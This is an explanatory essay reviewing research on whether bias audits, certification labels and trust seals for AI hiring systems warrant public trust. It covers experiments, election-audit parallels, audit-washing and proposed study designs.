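Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, for example by asking people how much they would trust an AI system from 0 to 100, but people's behaviour can differ considerably from their answers. Someone who distrusts hiring software may still apply for a job because every large employer in her field uses it, and participants in *No Thoughts Just AI* often followed recommendations they had rated as poor. Trustworthiness is a property of the software and the organisation that runs it, so surveys of applicants can't measure it.

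*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, argues that people's use or acceptance of AI doesn't show that they are relying on it appropriately. Refusing to use it can also be reasonable. For example, someone who believes that only a human should judge job applicants has no reason to change her mind because an audit found a good impact ratio.

### When is trust warranted?

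Irlenbusch draws on a definition by Jacovi and colleagues (2021), in which trust is warranted if the system's actual trustworthiness causes it. Warranted trust would fall if the system got worse. This suggests a test for audits: a good result should raise trust and a bad one should lower it, though not always by the same amount.

The exact amounts depend on how often the auditor is right. Suppose half of all hiring systems are fair, and a careful auditor passes 80% of the fair ones and 20% of the unfair ones. The chance that a system with a pass is fair is

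(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

A pass should therefore raise an applicant's confidence in the system from 50% to 80%, and a failure should lower it to 20%. If a lenient auditor passes every fair system and 90% of the unfair ones, a pass should raise her confidence only to 53%, but a failure should reduce it to zero.

If a lenient auditor passes 95% of systems, each pass raises confidence slightly and each rare fail lowers it a lot, so the changes cancel out. If auditors published results for every system, average confidence should therefore stay the same, but people should trust better systems more and worse ones less. A rise in the average would be warranted only if people had been too suspicious beforehand. Most experiments on AI audits and labels cannot test this because they showed people only favourable results, or no results at all.

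### Job advertisements that mention an audit

In *Communicating with job candidates about the ethical use of AI*, Xiong and Kim describe three online experiments with job advertisements from an invented company. The company disclosed in the advertisements that it used AI in hiring. In some versions it also mentioned either a third-party audit or information about the AI that candidates could see. Both measures came from New York's law, but the researchers presented them as voluntary. Each participant saw only one version.

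Mentioning the audit or the offer of information gave people a better opinion of the company and more trust in it than mentioning AI alone. People responded better to the audit when the advertisement said that AI made hiring faster, but when it brought up unconscious bias, the offer of information did more to increase their trust and their willingness to speak well of the company. Xiong and Kim conclude that applicants largely doubt that AI can reduce hiring bias, even if a third party audits it. Their account does not give the size of these effects.

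A bias audit therefore did less for trust than the alternative on the subject it is supposed to address. This may be because an applicant can use information herself, for example to ask for a human review, but to rely on an audit, she has to trust an auditor she knows nothing about. The experiments did not test this explanation.

The sample advertisement also contained no audit result. The company wrote only, "We have a third party audit our AI use to ensure ethical hiring practices." A New York employer could truthfully say that a third party audits its AI use even if the audit found an impact ratio of 0.33. Participants knew nothing about the software's performance, so any trust they gained from the sentence was not based on how the software performed.

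### Certification labels

A certification label, like those on organic food, indicates that a product has met a set of criteria. An outside body usually awards it after an audit. People who won't read the audit report may see only the label.

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 adults chosen to match the Swiss population by age and gender. Participants picked one high-stakes use of AI (hiring, loans or medical diagnosis) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated both, learned about an existing Swiss label for digital services, and then rated both again, assuming the AI had earned the label.

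*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three later experiments that randomly assigned people to see a label or not. The first two used an invented program, MyJob, which decides whom to invite to an interview. The third tested both high-stakes uses and low-stakes ones, such as music recommendations. In the table, "trust" means trust in the system's competence for these three experiments and general trust for the Swiss survey.

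| Experiment | Participants | Effect of the label on trust | Effect on willingness to use the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss survey, high-stakes uses | 302 | 49 to 58 out of 100 | 53 to 61 out of 100 |
| Swiss survey, low-stakes uses | The same 302 | 67 to 73 out of 100 | 72 to 76 out of 100 |
| MyJob, first experiment | 128, mostly in Germany | +0.95 on a 7-point scale | +1.10 |
| MyJob, second experiment, simple label | 232, mostly in Germany (all versions) | +2.06 | +2.21 |
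| Third experiment, detailed label | 846, mostly in the UK | +0.79 | +0.64 |

The Swiss survey had no comparison group. Participants answered the same questions before and after an explanation of the label, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected. Scharowski and colleagues report effects of 0.27 to 0.51 standard deviations, using the standard deviation of the changes in individual ratings. The first ratings varied much more, and the 9-point rise in trust for high-stakes uses is only about 0.3 of their standard deviation.

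Random assignment makes the later experiments more convincing, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The simple label raised trust about twice as much in the second experiment as in the first, although the program, the label and the method of recruitment were the same. The third experiment is the best guide because it was the largest and its participants resembled the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. But the researchers told its comparison group that the system had not received a label, so part of the difference in trust may come from people trusting a system less because it lacked one.

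In the second experiment, some participants saw a more detailed label that listed the EU expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. This label raised trust in the program's competence by 0.55 points more than the simple label did. The list showed what the certifiers had looked for, but added no evidence of how well the program had performed.

Fairness was also the criterion that people found hardest to interpret. The Swiss label covers security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction", which includes equal treatment of users. Of the 12 people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed, 11 indicated that the security criteria matched what they had in mind, but only two did so for fair user interaction. Some warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". In the survey, 81% preferred AI with a label, but 55% agreed that the label addressed their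 concerns.

A label on one system can also make people think less of another that has none. In the third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues showed everyone a second system with no label. People who had just seen a labelled system rated the second one's competence at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 4.2 among people who had not. They were also less willing to use it. That response makes sense if the unlabelled system had failed an audit, but it would be unfair to a small vendor with an equally good product who could not afford an audit.

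### When reassurance fails

Other studies found that reassurance had no benefit or backfired. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study, found that trust seals generally did not affect people's trust in AI systems. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal, although these people may be more trusting in general. Participants most wanted seals that verified the AI system, but understood those seals least.

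Cameron Piercy and Rebecca Baumler tested how nearly 250 people responded to a simple claim of fairness, the University of Kansas reported in *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* (2025). Participants completed an online job application exercise and learned whether they had succeeded. The researchers attributed the decision to a hiring manager, an algorithm, or a manager using an algorithm. They told some participants that this decision-maker had made 1,000 hiring decisions and was known to be unbiased.

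The claim made people view the manager more favourably, with or without an algorithm. When the claim was about the algorithm alone, people thought the decision was less fair than if they had heard no such claim. Piercy advises companies to say little about their use of AI, "whether or not that is the just thing to do". But the experiment tested an unsupported assertion, not an audit, so it doesn't show that publishing evidence would also backfire.

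Something similar happens with security and privacy badges on websites. *Why So Skeptical?*, an online experiment with 757 people, found that those who were sceptical of such badges trusted the provider less and felt less protected. It also reports that scepticism made people more likely to suspect manipulation.

The source of the assurance may explain some of the differences between these studies. In their third experiment, De Almeida and colleagues told participants that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after an expert panel checked the system, whereas the applicants in Kansas had only an assertion. If the source matters, a company's own statement that it "tests for bias" may do little to build trust or may even reduce it, while the same results might reassure people if they came from an institution they already trusted.

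### Lessons from election audits

Election audits offer better evidence on how people respond to an audit's findings. In these audits, officials typically recount a sample of the ballots and compare the result with the original count. In a 2023 conference paper, *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues tested how 2,000 Americans responded to hypothetical audits.

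The researchers gave everyone the result of a presidential election and told some people that an audit had confirmed it. Some of them were also told that the audit had changed the vote total, by either 0.02% or 1%. A separate question described a candidate who had won by 1,000 votes and an audit that changed the count by 10, 100 or 500. A further experiment compared audits that differed in features such as size, the number of errors found, who conducted them and how officials announced the results.

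Who conducted the audit and how officials announced it mattered more to voters than the number of errors, unless the errors were exceptionally large. An audit that found a typical number of errors raised confidence slightly, if at all.

This is encouraging for organisations that are afraid to publish minor faults. If people respond to AI audits in the same way, a vendor could admit that it missed one retest without losing much trust, and the admission might make the rest of its report more believable.

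If readers pay more attention to the auditor's name and the announcement than to the results, a respected firm that tests very little could reassure them more than an unknown firm that tests thoroughly. This is a risk because improving an audit's presentation costs a company less than improving its software. People who can't check the figures can reasonably judge an audit by who did it, but only if the firm's reputation reflects the quality of its work.

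Voters also had a good reason to ignore small errors, but readers of a bias audit don't. If a candidate wins by 1,000 votes and the audit finds 10 mistakes, the right person still won. In hiring, each applicant gets a separate decision, so anyone the software wrongly rejects loses a chance at the job, even if the impact ratio is above 0.8.

### Do staff, buyers and regulators rely on audits?

Most participants in these experiments were potential applicants, consumers or voters. Recruiters, buyers and regulators have more influence over how an organisation uses AI, but there is less evidence about how audits affect them.

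Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, interviewed 16 people, most of them engineers, developers or others who used AI at work. The researchers showed them labels for two image-recognition models. The labels were based on the energy labels the EU requires on appliances. One software developer compared the experience to shopping for a washing machine and called the label "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true".

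The 16 interviewees' trust in the labels depended mainly on how usable the labels were and how credible the issuer was. They disagreed about whether companies should certify their own models or use a third party, whereas the Swiss interviewees strongly preferred independent auditors. Seeing energy use on the label made some of the 16 pay more attention to it, so a label that leaves out bias might draw attention away from bias, although the study did not test this. The sample was small, and five of the 16 had worked with at least one of the researchers.

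Specialists may be more cautious about certificates than the public. *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI of interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay people, reports that the lay people viewed certification more positively. Both groups preferred independent certifiers. The experts wanted new checks whenever the system was updated, while the lay people preferred annual checks. The experts' preference fits the evidence that a language model can change in much less than a year.

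Investors appear to want assessments of companies' AI practices that they can't produce themselves. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 56 people who work in venture capital. Of these, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey doesn't show whether investors would read an outside assessment critically.

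The German Marshall Fund describes privacy assessments in the United States as a discouraging precedent for regulators. When the Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company in several cases during the same period, including some suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law. Chris Hoofnagle, whose research the fund cites, found that success in these assessments had little to do with good privacy practice.

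Part of the problem was that these assessments compare a company with its own goals, much as the auditors required by Illinois will compare AI developers with frameworks that the developers wrote. A regulator who sees only the favourable conclusion could easily miss that. New York's enforcement agency, by contrast, reviewed audits that were public and full of figures, but it still missed most of the potential violations that the state's auditors found.

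The main risk with recruiters is that a clean audit could lead them to check the software less. People already follow biased recommendations even without a clean audit. If one led a recruiter to review 20 rejections a week instead of 50, she would catch fewer mistakes, but a survey would probably record the change as increased trust. An employer could look for this effect by comparing how often recruiters overrule the software before and after they learn that it passed.

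### The case for certification

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue for certification in a July 2026 paper from the Digital Trust Council. They say that companies that invest in safe and fair AI can't prove it to outsiders, so the market doesn't reward them. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the slang for bad used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so sellers have little reason to offer good ones.

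Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that voluntary disclosure doesn't solve the problem of trust. A company that publishes its system's limitations gives competitors and plaintiffs a list of its weaknesses, while a competitor that stays silent avoids that risk. Readers also can't be sure that the disclosures are true. The researchers therefore want independent bodies to certify how systems perform in actual use, covering both benefits and harms. A certificate for hiring software would depend on how real applicants fared, as well as on the vendor's policies and tests before release.

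An experiment in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) supports the economic part of this argument. Participants did three kinds of task, such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. The researchers varied how many of the systems were poor and how much participants knew about them.

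When people didn't know how accurate each system was, they used AI too little when most systems were good and too much when many were bad. When they could see each system's accuracy, they avoided the bad ones more often and made better decisions, although their decisions improved less when most systems were bad. They did not delegate to AI more often, so measuring only how much they used it would have suggested that the information had no effect.

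Participants still delegated too little when they had more information. In one version, they saw both accuracy and data quality, which together revealed how good each system was. They avoided the bad systems but delegated only about 58% of their decisions, even though the good systems were right 90% of the time. This left them about 20% worse off than if they had delegated every decision.

The accuracy scores in this experiment, however, were true and described the systems people were choosing between. In the label experiments, people became more willing to use AI even though they saw no results. Together, these findings suggest that certification could reward good vendors but could also reward vendors who bought an easy certificate. Customers may be unable to tell a demanding certifier from a lenient one, just as they may be unable to tell a good AI system from a bad one.

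Papakonstantinou and colleagues also cite a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of the US public and 55% of AI experts expressed little or no confidence that companies would handle AI responsibly. Some of that distrust may be justified, and a label that removed justified distrust would leave people worse off, so certification should increase confidence only in companies that deserve it.

### The charge of audit-washing

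Audit-washing means using a weak or narrow audit to make a system look sounder than the evidence shows. The German Marshall Fund compares it to greenwashing, in which a company gets credit for environmental measures that are mostly cosmetic. HireVue's announcement is a plausible example, because it made an audit of one product seem broader than it was.

A company can also get credit for an honest audit without acting on it. In 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned an audit of its effects on civil rights. In their final 89-page report, published in July 2020, the auditors called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all. The German Marshall Fund says the risk of audit-washing remained because nothing obliged the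 company to change.

Facebook's public audit seems less worrying than a favourable audit that nobody can read. The report led to damaging headlines, and critics could quote it when the company failed to improve. A company that wanted an audit mainly for publicity would do better to keep the report private and announce only that an audit had taken place.

Announcing an audit in the job advertisements increased participants' trust in the invented company, even though they didn't know the audit's quality or results. The detailed label, which listed principles, is further evidence that people respond to signs of scrutiny without seeing the findings.

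But the public is harder to fool than the charge sometimes implies. Trust seals had no general effect in the study by Wischnewski and colleagues, and the applicants in Kansas reacted badly to an unsupported claim. When the subject was bias, even a third-party audit had less effect than an offer of information.

General scepticism about audits doesn't protect people very well either. If people ignore every audit, they avoid being misled by bad ones, but they also learn nothing from good ones, and an honest vendor gains nothing by paying for one. To tell good audits from bad, people need to know what the auditor tested, what the results were and whether the auditor has ever failed anyone.

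### How researchers could test for warranted trust

Most of the AI studies used invented companies or systems, described audits and labels only in favourable terms, and measured attitudes once. Real applicants may learn that an employer passed its audit and later hear that a friend was wrongly rejected. In a summary of research on AI certification, OwnYourAI reports that when a system performs unreliably, people lose more trust in it if it was certified. If so, measuring trust only once, just after people see a label, would exaggerate the label's lasting benefit.

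Labels could also show bad results. *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) tested data security and privacy labels, aiming to give people appropriate levels of trust or distrust. Unlike a mark that appears only on products that pass, a graded label for hiring software, like an energy label, might distinguish a tool that barely passed from one that did well in every job.

A better experiment would have people choose hiring software over several rounds and pay them more for choosing tools that treat groups equally. The researchers would know which tools were biased, and would show some participants results from a careful auditor and others results from a lenient one, along with each auditor's record. With the pass rates in the earlier example, a pass from the careful auditor should raise confidence from 50% to about 80%, but a pass from the lenient one should raise it only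 to 53%. If confidence rose equally in both groups, participants would be responding to the word "audit" rather than the evidence behind it. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 400 people in each group, which is affordable for an online study.

Employers could run a simpler version with real applicants. An employer that already has to publish its audit could include the impact ratios in a randomly chosen half of its job advertisements, while the rest mention only that an audit exists. It could then compare how many people applied and how many asked for a human review, and check whether either number depended on how good the ratios were.
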